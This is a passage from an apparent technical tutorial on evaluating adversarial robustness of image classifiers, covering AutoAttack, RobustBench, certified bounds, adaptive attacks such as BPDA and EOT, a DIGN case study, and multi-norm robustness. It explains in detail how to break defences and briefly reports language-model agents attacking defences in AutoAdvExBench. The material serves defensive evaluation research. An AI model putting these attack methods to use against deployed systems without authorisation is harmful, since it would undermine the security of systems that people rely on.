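| Bilateral training | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.60 |
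| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.40 |

On the first two networks, accuracy is nearly the same under all three gradient attacks, and worst-case accuracy is barely lower than under the best single attack. The cross-entropy attack fails almost completely on the level-set network, which has 81.30% accuracy without an attack. It fails because the network's scores are overconfident, and ordinary PGD became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided those scores by a constant. On the k-winners network, FAB causes no additional misclassifications, while Square does better than any gradient attack.

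Targeted APGD with the ratio loss was the most dependable single attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network, while every other attack was at least 59 points behind on some network. It is probably the best choice for an evaluator who can run only one more attack after PGD.

### A lead that disappears under AutoAttack

Results for the single-step method Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2026 show why APGD alone is not enough. The method's lead over TDAT almost vanishes under AutoAttack, much as its lead over FGSM-PGK did. The results below, in per cent, are for the best checkpoints on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

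| Method | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | APGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDAT | 66.28 | 55.41 | 55.10 | 49.99 | 48.06 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 68.44 | 59.33 | 59.48 | 49.86 | 48.08 |
| Difference | +2.16 | +3.92 | +4.38 | −0.13 | +0.02 |

A lead of 0.02 points is two images out of 10,000. At the final checkpoints, the new method leads by 0.80 points under AutoAttack, so it may still have some advantage late in training, but a far smaller one than its lead under PGD.

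Accuracy was 59.48% under APGD, slightly higher than the 59.33% under PGD, so a better step size did not help. C&W cut accuracy to 49.86%, most of the way to AutoAttack's 48.08%. The APGD run probably used cross-entropy, the loss that PGD normally uses. If so, PGD and APGD give similar results because they miss the same errors, and that similarity is weak evidence that few errors remain.

The gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack varies between methods. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for its own single-step method at 8/255, a gap of almost nine points. For the random-start FGSM network in the 2020 table, the gap from the reported PGD score was less than three points. Subtracting a typical gap from a PGD score therefore can't replace running the other attacks.

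### RobustBench

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to published models under common rules. Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- their gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero;
- they give the same output every time for the same image;
- they do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying.

Models that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without being much more robust, and no standard attack works reliably on all of them. Researchers who submit a model must also have a public paper and share the trained network. If they don't share the network, the leaderboard marks the result as unverified and may later remove it.

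AutoAttack prints a warning when Square lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. The k-winners network prompted this rule. AutoAttack had left it with 18.50% accuracy, which fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one. Other warnings appear when a model seems to break one of the three conditions. Any of these warnings is a reason to design a stronger attack.

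The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks models by the second figure. These were the leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 in April 2026, in per cent.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
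| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| WideResNet-70-16 trained with diffusion images | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |

MeanSparse is a component added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its features. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names the MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but this is correct only for the AutoAttack column. The paper also dates all 98 models in this category to between 2018 and 2024, so the leaderboard may lack newer networks that nobody has submitted.

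All five networks are much larger than the ResNet-18 in the worked example, and their developers trained them with tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A new method for ResNet-18 could be a real advance and still score 20 points below them, so the fair comparison is with a similar network trained on similar data.

RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for corruptions, with no attacker, which ranks models by average accuracy over the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and severities. In August 2025, two networks were tied for first place at 92.78%, compared with 73.46% for a normally trained network. The sixth entry, at 89.60%, is apparently the network from Kireev and colleagues that had only 0.16% accuracy under attack in the *OODRobustBench* comparison. The best network trained for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 reached 82.82%.

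Even that average hides large differences. On 1,000 images with the most severe fog, Croce and colleagues measured 74.4% accuracy for the normally trained network and between 22.0% and 38.8% for three networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks.

Neither leaderboard tests attacks on corrupted images, but RobustBench's software can load any corruption and severity, and AutoAttack can run on the resulting images. AutoAttack uses about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries on an image that survives every attack, so the 1,500 corrupted images suggested for the ε sweep would need at most 2.9 million gradient steps and 7.5 million queries per model. It also makes sense to run the two APGD attacks on a larger sample, since they usually find nearly all the errors when gradients are sound.

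Some researchers shorten the suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it had little effect on the networks tested, and uses a fixed quarter of the images. Its accuracies are about half a point above those on RobustBench. Shortening the suite is reasonable when every model is tested the same way, but half a point is more than the lead many papers report, so such scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

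### Where AutoAttack overestimates robustness

AutoAttack assumes that a model is deterministic and that its gradients are useful. Randomised defences break the first assumption, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports one whose robustness AutoAttack overestimated. A more suitable PGD attack cut its robust accuracy to around 20–30%. AutoAttack can also be unreliable on deterministic models, as several leaderboard entries show. Each row below compares a network before and after researchers added a component. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard.

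| Added component | Original network, AutoAttack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first-ranked network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, fourth-ranked network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 network | 42.67 | 44.78 | 42.25 |
| Neural ODE block | 66.58 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

The component seems to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points under AutoAttack, but every modified network scores below the original under the best known attack. For MeanSparse, the stronger attack still used APGD but replaced the component with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. For the neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation, the stronger evaluation added perturbations computed on the original network. Both changes are simple, and neither is part of AutoAttack.

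These are the same kind of false gain that PGD fails to detect, but smaller. The largest, for the neural ODE block, would have looked like several years of progress on the leaderboard.

A team can also overfit to a fixed suite without intending to. Suppose it trains 20 variants of a method, all with a true robust accuracy of 45%, and AutoAttack misses existing adversarial examples for 1% to 4% of images, depending on the variant. The team keeps the variant with the highest score, 49%. A baseline with the same true robust accuracy and a typical miss rate of 2.5% scores 47.5%. The method then appears to gain 1.5 points, but only because the team chose the variant on which AutoAttack works worst. Choosing checkpoints by their AutoAttack score has the same effect.

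One precaution is to keep a strong attack out of development and run it once at the end. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) does something close to this. Its single-step training method reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, 0.35 points above another method, NuAT. Under a second suite, based on a constraint-relaxation attack, the two scored 50.44% and 50.11%, so the lead was nearly unchanged. FAB and Square found no errors that the two APGD attacks had missed, which is also evidence against gradient masking. The lead is small, about twice the standard deviation between training runs.

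Some general attacks are also stronger than AutoAttack. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites a study in which the Margin Decomposition attack outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Margin Decomposition addresses imbalanced gradients, where one term of the margin loss has a much larger gradient than the other and pulls the attack in a poor direction. RobustBench invites researchers to submit results from such attacks, partly to prevent defences from adapting to AutoAttack.

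### Certified lower bounds

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no combination of attacks can provide. The simplest way to compute one is interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range it could take under the perturbation limit and calculates the resulting range at each layer of the network.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and two hidden units:

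h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂).

The margin is h₂ − h₁, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for this input. With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4, so h₁ is at most 0.4 and h₂ is at least 0.6. The margin is therefore at least 0.2, so no attack within this limit can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

With ε = 0.2, the same calculation gives h₁ ≤ 0.6 and h₂ ≥ 0.4, so the margin could be as low as −0.2 and the method cannot certify the input. But the model is robust. The calculation used x₁ = 0.7 in the first unit and x₁ = 0.3 in the second, which is impossible for a single input. If x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is 2x₂, which is at least 0.2. If x₁ is smaller, the margin is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.6.

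Splitting the problem into cases this way gives an exact answer, but each hidden unit that might be on or off can double the number of cases, and a large network has many thousands of such units. Verifiers therefore combine approximate bounds with a limited number of splits. Researchers also train networks to keep these bounds tight, which usually lowers accuracy.

In 2023, Alessandro De Palma and colleagues reported about 64% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for a network with about 80% clean accuracy. The best of four single-step training methods in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* kept 76.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. The 12-point gap is between different networks, and it mixes errors that AutoAttack may have missed with robustness that nobody has been able to prove. A certificate at 2/255 also does not quite cover ε = 0.01, the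 smallest limit in the worked example.

Certification software can have bugs. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that exposed errors in three established verifiers. Running AutoAttack on the certified images is a useful check, because a successful attack would contradict a certificate for the same image at the same ε.

### Bracketing robust accuracy

A network's robust accuracy lies between its certified lower bound and the upper bound found by attacking it. One RobustBench entry, a five-layer network, has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided, so no stronger attack could reduce the score by more than 0.4 points. But this near-certainty comes with low clean accuracy, as the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

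Croce and Hein describe a handwritten-digit classifier with a verified accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 93.96% at ε = 0.3. They note that it was the most robust digit classifier they tested, even though its developers had trained it for certification.

Comparisons between methods are much more secure when each method's robust accuracy has a certified lower bound and an upper bound from attacks. Suppose a baseline's robust accuracy is between 40% and 44%, and a new method's is between 46% and 52%. The real gain is then between 2 points (46 − 44) and 12 points (52 − 40). Proving that a gain exists requires only the new method's certified bound and the baseline's accuracy under attack. If the certified bound is higher, the new method is more robust on those test images at that perturbation limit, even if the attack on the baseline was weak.

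Most adversarially trained networks cannot pass this test at 8/255 because their certified bounds are too low. An evaluator might still certify a useful share of images at a smaller limit. If the brackets overlap, the test does not settle the question. Failure to certify is not evidence that a method is weak.

### Certificates for corrupted images

A verifier can start from a stored CIFAR-10-C image as easily as from a clean one. The certificate then covers every further perturbation of up to ε around the foggy or noisy image, but not the fog or noise itself. The verifier cannot certify an image that the model misclassifies, so certified accuracy on a corruption cannot exceed the model's ordinary accuracy on it. Reporting both numbers for each corruption shows whether a low certified score comes from misclassified images or from loose bounds.

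Certifying robustness to a corruption is a separate task, and some corruptions can be described with a simple formula. Brightness can be treated as one number b added to every pixel. If b ranges from −0.2 to 0.2 in the two-input network, the difference x₁ − x₂ stays at 0.2, so h₁ does not change. The sum ranges from 0.4 to 1.2, which keeps the margin at 0.2 or more. Interval bounds can certify this change because both inputs move together, although they failed when each input could move by 0.2 independently.

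Frost, spatter and noise depend on random patterns, and a certificate for all possible patterns would be much harder to obtain.

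## Building an attack for the particular training method

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every network, so it can miss errors that a small change to one of them would expose, as it did with MeanSparse. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that the attacker begins once the defence is complete and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the evaluator has to design a new attack.

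### The steps of an adaptive attack

1. List everything the method changed: the training loss, the layers, the preprocessing, any randomness, and the rule that turns scores into an answer. Read the code as well as the paper, since the two sometimes differ.
2. Ask how each change could hinder a gradient attack. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, for example, and noise makes each gradient differ from the next.
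3. Choose a loss that rises only when the model gets closer to a wrong answer.
4. Replace any component that blocks the gradient, and average over any randomness.
5. Attack a similar model without the defence, and try the resulting images on the defended model.

The choice of loss is easy to get wrong. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence that has one detector per class and answers with the class whose detector scores highest. Its developers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. If the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 3, adding 10 to both raises that loss by 10 but leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr's team targeted one wrong class at a time, using a loss that compared its score with the highest score among the other classes, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

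The last step is a transfer attack, which checks the other steps. Someone who can see a model's gradients can also use attacks that don't use them, so the best direct attack should do at least as well as a transferred one. In one case that Athalye and colleagues studied, accuracy was 80% under the developers' direct attack but only 67% on attack images computed for a different network, so the direct attack was missing errors. A failed transfer attack proves much less, because even the best ones typically succeed less than half the time.

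### Replacing a component that blocks the gradient

A program computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass calculates the network's output, and the backward pass works out how that output depends on each earlier value. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real component in the forward pass but substitutes a smoother function in the backward pass. If a preprocessor g changes the image only slightly before the classifier f receives it, the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

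∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

Suppose g rounds a pixel value to the nearest 0.1 and the classifier's margin is g(x) − 0.55. At x = 0.62, the rounded value is 0.6 and the margin is 0.05. A tiny change to x does not change the rounded value, so the true gradient is zero and PGD does not move x. BPDA treats the slope of g as 1 and lowers x. With ε = 0.1, x reaches 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, and the margin becomes −0.05.

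Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also found that using the substitute in both passes was much less effective or failed completely, because the attack then targets a different model.

The defence with 80% accuracy was *thermometer encoding*, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros showing which thresholds it exceeds. Under the BPDA attack, its accuracy fell to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%. The developers had trained the network against their own weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that attack.

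### Averaging over randomness

If a network adds random noise to each image, a perturbation that works with one noise draw may fail with the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a perturbation that works on average. At every step, the attacker computes the gradient with K independent draws ξ₁, …, ξ_K and follows their mean:

ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y, ξₖ).

Let μ be the exact average gradient, vₖ the difference between the k-th gradient and μ, and V the expected value of ‖vₖ‖². The error of the estimate is (1/K) Σ vₖ. Squaring it gives K terms of the form ‖vₖ‖² and many products vᵢ · vⱼ. The products average to zero because the draws are independent, which leaves

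E‖ĝ − μ‖² = (1/K²) · K · V = V/K.

Quadrupling the number of samples therefore halves the typical error. The attack's effectiveness depends on the error relative to the gradient, V/(K‖μ‖²). If the gradients vary widely and share only a weak common direction, 20 samples may be far too few.

An attack on a randomised defence has to average over the randomness at every step. The Mixup Inference paper, which proposed blending each image with random others as a defence, instead averaged the finished perturbations from several attacks, and accuracy stayed at about 57%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged within each step and reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the same network scores without blending.

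Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an error when a network can give different answers to the same image. Averaging over many random draws gives the accuracy of a single prediction, but an attacker who can resubmit an image is more likely to succeed. If an image has a 5% chance of being misclassified on each draw, it has a 64% chance of being misclassified at least once in 20 attempts. To rule out lucky draws, Athalye and colleagues also scored one attack by counting only images that the network misclassified ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%.

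### What broke earlier defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven obstructed gradients through faulty or missing derivatives, randomness, or long computations in which gradients vanish or explode. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up.

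By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially weakened all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for six of the image defences. The perturbation limit is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defence | What the new attack did | Before | After |
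|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | Averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | Moved the features towards a wrong class's centre | 24 | under 0.5 |
| Error-correcting codes | Removed a numerically unstable final calculation | 57 | under 5 |
| Ensemble diversity | Took more and larger steps, then tried a different attack | 48.4 | 0 |
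| Mixup Inference | Averaged gradients through the blending | 57 | 43.9 |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Combined BPDA with 40 EOT samples | 50 | 32 |

The first row shows how much a standard suite can miss, since AutoAttack had left a k-winners network with 18.50% accuracy. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, shows the value of combining BPDA with EOT, because its developers had used BPDA without EOT. The same kind of network kept over 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net made it less robust.

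None of these attacks needed new methods. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers had often reused an attack that broke another defence, without checking whether it suited their own. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. Simple attacks also make it easier to find out why an attempt failed.

### When only the training changed

Many methods in this field, including plain adversarial training, produce an ordinary network with no preprocessor and no randomness. There is then nothing for BPDA to replace or EOT to average over, but training can still make standard attacks work poorly.

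The Max-Mahalanobis loss, for example, trains the network to place each image's features near a fixed centre for its class, and the network predicts the class with the nearest centre. Tramèr and colleagues noticed a very unusual gap in the scores, with the largest near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant made the cross-entropy attack slightly stronger, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. Directly attacking the distances to the centres, which determine the prediction, lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

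Ensemble diversity also changed only the training loss, to make several networks disagree about the wrong classes. Nothing in that loss obviously hinders gradients, but two of the reported results were odd. The ensemble beat an adversarially trained network, and PGD did worse from a random start than from the image itself. The developers had run PGD for only ten steps, and adapting the attack mostly meant running it for long enough. At ε = 0.01, the smallest limit in the LIME example, tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. Another attack, which starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, fooled the ensemble on the remaining images.

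A trainer may penalise the length of the loss gradient in the hope that small changes to the image will have little effect. The network can instead satisfy the penalty by becoming overconfident. With two classes, multiplying all scores by s makes the length of the cross-entropy gradient proportional to s/(1 + e^(sm)), where m is the original margin. For m = 1, raising s from 1 to 10 reduces this expression about 600-fold, from 0.27 to 0.00045, without changing any predictions. The evaluator should therefore measure the gradient of the margin divided by the margin, because scaling does not change this ratio.

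A penalty can flatten the loss only in a small region around each training image. The gradient then gives little guidance to an attack that starts there, even if the loss rises steeply further out. The attack can instead start at the edge of the perturbation limit, start from a misclassified image, or average gradients over a wider neighbourhood, as in the k-winners attack. GradAlign is less of a concern because it steadies the gradient's direction, which tends to make the gradient more informative.

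TRADES can also mask gradients, even though its loss looks harmless:

L = CE( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ).

TRADES trains a network to minimize its cross-entropy loss on each image plus β times the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities for the image and for an attacked copy. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that some training runs produce networks with much higher accuracy under PGD than under AutoAttack, and attributes this to gradient masking. Small batches, a low β, a high learning rate and more classes made this gap more likely. Some runs recovered as training continued. Because a good result for one TRADES network doesn't guarantee the same for another, an evaluator should test every trained network that contributes to a reported average.

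LIME refinement sets some features to zero and penalizes the network's sensitivity to them, so an attack should account for both changes. If the deployed network still zeroes those features, the attack has to include that step. Otherwise, an attacker could first move the flagged pixels by the full ±ε and then run PGD with the margin loss, since the penalty only makes the network insensitive to small changes in those pixels. The best source model for a transfer attack would be the same ResNet-18 trained on FGSM images without LIME.

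### DIGN

In *DIGN*, Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026) describe a defence that needs most of these techniques. They freeze the weights of a TRADES-trained network and insert a tiny trainable network, called an adapter, before each activation function. The adapters add about 6% more parameters. Ye and colleagues train them adversarially while adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every pixel value. The finished system adds fresh noise to each image, then applies a bilateral filter 50 times. This filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which removes noise but preserves edges.

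The noise and filter come from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026). They theorize that noise helps when errors lie in thin strands around an image, because a random shift usually moves the image out of a strand, and that filtering helps when errors lie far from natural images. For one adversarially trained network, the combination raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%, but an EOT version of the attack reduced this to 62.36%.

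DIGN reports a much larger gain. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original TRADES network | 46.99 |
| With noise but no adapters | 39.04 |
| With noise and adapters | 69.99 |
| With adapters, but no noise at inference | 37.38 |
| Complete system with noise, adapters and filter | 76.11 |

The full system is 82.31% accurate without an attack, so the attack lowers accuracy by only about six points. The result would put a small network, trained on no extra images, above the much larger RobustBench leaders. Ye and colleagues attacked the full system with exact gradients and 20 EOT samples, and also ran two other attacks. Accuracy was 75.69% under Square, which uses no gradients, and 75.81% under a BPDA variant that Stalder's team had designed for noise and filters. The three attacks give accuracies within half a point of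 each other, which looks reassuring.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AutoAttack here consists of only two APGD attacks and counts successes cumulatively, so its score is not directly comparable with an average over fresh noise draws. Ye and colleagues did use such an average for three attacks, and accuracy was 79.57% under PGD, 78.26% under a 100-step PGD attack with the C&W loss, and 75.69% under Square. Square lowered accuracy more than both gradient attacks, although it is usually weaker than they are when gradients are reliable.

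The BPDA variant switches off the noise while computing the attack and treats the filter as the identity in the backward pass. With 20 steps and no random start, it still caused more errors than 20-step PGD with exact gradients, so the exact gradients are unreliable for attacking this network. An ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 82.22%, although it lowered the original TRADES network's accuracy by 24 points.

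The drop to 37.38% without noise should be measured from 69.99%, because that test also omitted the filter. The test used a targeted attack, which is often stronger, and the adapters had trained only on noisy images, though they still reached 81.90% on noiseless images that were not attacked. Under attack without noise, the network was less robust than the TRADES network it came from, so the extra robustness depends entirely on the noise. Either the noise moves images out of thin regions of error, as Stalder's theory predicts, or it mainly prevents the attacker from finding the right direction.

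Results with more EOT samples point towards the second explanation, at least for the unfiltered system. Its accuracy under PGD was 74.90% with 5 samples, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30, and was still falling. Ye and colleagues also measured how well gradients from different noise draws agree. The average cosine similarity was 0.43 for the network with noise alone but only 0.00095 with the adapters. They attribute the defence's success to this near-independence.

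Those cosines give a rough estimate of how many samples an attacker needs. If all the gradients have about the same length, the average cosine equals ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + V). With noise alone, V is then about 1.3 times ‖μ‖², and 20 samples give a relative squared error of 0.07. With the adapters, V is about 1,050 times ‖μ‖², and 20 samples give a relative squared error of about 52, so the random error is about seven times as long as the gradient being estimated. Matching the noise-only accuracy would take about 16,000 samples, compared with the 20,000 that Tramèr's team used against k-winners.

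A weak common gradient could also mean that no single perturbation does much harm across noise draws, which would be real robustness. The cosines alone aren't enough to tell whether this is the case, because they measure the common gradient's size only relative to the individual gradients.

The filter makes the question harder to answer. With it, accuracy falls only from 80.49% at 5 samples to 79.67% at 30. Ye and colleagues interpret this as greater stability. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter masks gradients, because their own defence lost much of its advantage at large perturbation limits under the BPDA variant. It kept some of that advantage, so they conclude that part of the gain is real. DIGN's exact gradients must pass back through 50 filters in a row, which gives more opportunity for masking.

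Several further tests would help to decide:

- Keep the noise, treat the filter as the identity in the backward pass, and average 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 gradients per step. None of the reported attacks combines BPDA for the filter with EOT for the noise, the combination that worked on ME-Net.
- Transfer perturbations from the original TRADES network, from the version with noise but no adapters, and from the unfiltered version. All three share DIGN's frozen weights.
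- Run the large-ε check on the complete system.
- Tell the attacker which noise draw the network will use. This gives the attacker more than the threat model allows, so success would not break the defence, but it would show how much depends on unpredictability.

With 100 steps on 100 images, the largest average takes 200 million forward and backward passes, or about five and a half hours at the 10,000 passes a second assumed earlier. The filter would make it longer. If accuracy stays near 76%, the gain is probably real. If it falls to the 40s, the adapters have made errors harder to find without removing them. Based on the existing results, a substantial fall is more likely than not.

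A transfer test has raised doubts about another randomised defence, the network of coupled oscillators with random starting states in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026). Its accuracy was 76.63% under AutoAttack with 20 EOT samples, but only 70.59% on adversarial images computed for an ordinary ResNet-50. An attack made without using the defended network therefore caused more errors than one designed to use its gradients. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower the score further. This problem does not affect the defence's 82.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which was measured without an attacker.

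### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this with language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that fool it. The best combination of agents broke 87% of textbook defences but only 37% of real ones.

The benchmark has 24 textbook defences with clean, simple code, taken from a Google self-study course, and 51 real implementations from 46 research papers. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe searching more than 600,000 papers for defences and discarding most of the candidates because the code would not run. Some of the remaining defences already had published attacks, so an agent might have remembered the answer. But giving agents the published attack paper did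 not improve their results much.

Success on textbook code was a poor guide to success on research code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the textbook defences but 13% of the real ones, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. In the earlier version of the benchmark, the best agent had broken 21% of the real defences. Current models are much better than all of these at long programming tasks, so 37% probably understates what agents can do today.

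An evaluator doesn't have to trust an agent's account of what it did, because they can run the usual check of the saved images on the unmodified network. For a randomised network, the check needs fresh noise draws. If the agent finds no images that the network misclassifies, that is weak evidence of robustness, especially if it used only standard attacks.

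## Testing other norms and unseen corruptions

A gain that holds under a well-designed adaptive attack is probably real for that attack's norm and perturbation limit, but it may not extend to other perturbations. To find out, the evaluator keeps the model fixed and tests it first under other norms and then on corruptions not used in training.

### Average and worst-case accuracy over several attack types

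Suppose an evaluator tests a model against ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ1 perturbations and small rotations. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Each type i has its own set of allowed perturbations Sᵢ, and A(S) is the robust accuracy against a set S. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define two error rates, which in terms of accuracy are

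A_avg = (1/n) Σᵢ A(Sᵢ), A_worst = A(S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every type of perturbation. Several attacks under one limit are scored the same way, but a second ℓ∞ attack gives a better estimate of the same robust accuracy, whereas a second norm changes the accuracy being estimated. A worst-case score therefore means little without the list of norms and limits it covers.

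Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 against one or two types of attack. The attacks were limited to 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2000/255 (about 7.84) for ℓ1, 30 degrees for rotations and 3 pixels for shifts. Within its limit, an ℓ1 attacker can move seven pixel values across their whole range but can't move all 3,072 values by 4/255, because that would require a total change of about 48. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 test images.

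| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1, average | ℓ∞ and ℓ1, worst case | ℓ∞ and rotation, average | ℓ∞ and rotation, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 44.9 | 16.4 | 40.0 | 8.7 |
| The other type only | 60.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 | 0.0 |
| Both types, mean of the two losses | 62.5 | 59.4 | 73.0 | 65.2 |
| Both types, higher of the two losses | 64.1 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 65.7 |

The ℓ∞-trained network has 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 0% for an undefended network. This gain is real but narrow, and averages can hide how narrow such a gain is. For example, the network trained only on rotations averages 41.3% accuracy across attack types, but an attacker who can choose the type defeats it on every image.

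Training on both types helps, but it loses some accuracy compared with training a separate network for each. The separate networks reached 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1. A single network that matched both could have had a worst-case accuracy of 66.2%, but the best one reached 61.1%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts might lower Tramèr and Boneh's figures, though Tramèr and Boneh state that they used 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

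### Why robustness to one type can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that for some data no classifier can resist both types. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. A strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Another d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d. With d = 3,072 and α = 2, η is only 0.036, but the sign of the weak features' sum still gives the correct label 97.7% of the time.

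An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can shift every weak feature from one class's pattern to the other's, but can barely change x₀. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can flip the sign of x₀. The sum of the weak features has a mean of about 111 in magnitude, and this attacker can change that sum by at most 2.

The ℓ∞ attacker can shift the weak features of an input from class +1, and the ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input from class −1. Both altered inputs then have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. They follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite correct labels, so any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than always answering +1.

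Photographs are far more complicated than the data in the proof, and Tramèr and Boneh say that such results don't necessarily carry over to real data. On CIFAR-10, resisting both types lowered accuracy by about five points, so the conflict there is partial at most. The proof still shows why an evaluator can't assume that a gain in one norm extends to another.

### Running an attack in another norm

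PGD needs a different step for each norm. If g is the gradient, the step that raises the loss fastest is along sign(g) for ℓ∞ and along g/‖g‖₂ for ℓ2. For ℓ1, it changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 50 steps would alter at most 50 of the image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1 attack, SLIDE, instead changes all the values with gradients in the top few per cent. An evaluator who runs plain ℓ1 PGD may find few errors only because the attack is slow.

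Gradient masking can also appear in one norm but not another. Tramèr and Boneh found that a digit classifier trained against ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3 had learned filters of the form max(0, a(x − 0.3)), where a is a positive constant. Most pixels in these images are black, with x = 0. An ℓ∞ attacker can't raise them above 0.3, so the filter does protect against ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker could raise a few of them to 1, but the filter's gradient is zero at x = 0, so the gradient PGD follows doesn't point toward this change. A classifier trained on all three norms seemed robust to gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks but kept only 52% accuracy under gradient-free attacks.

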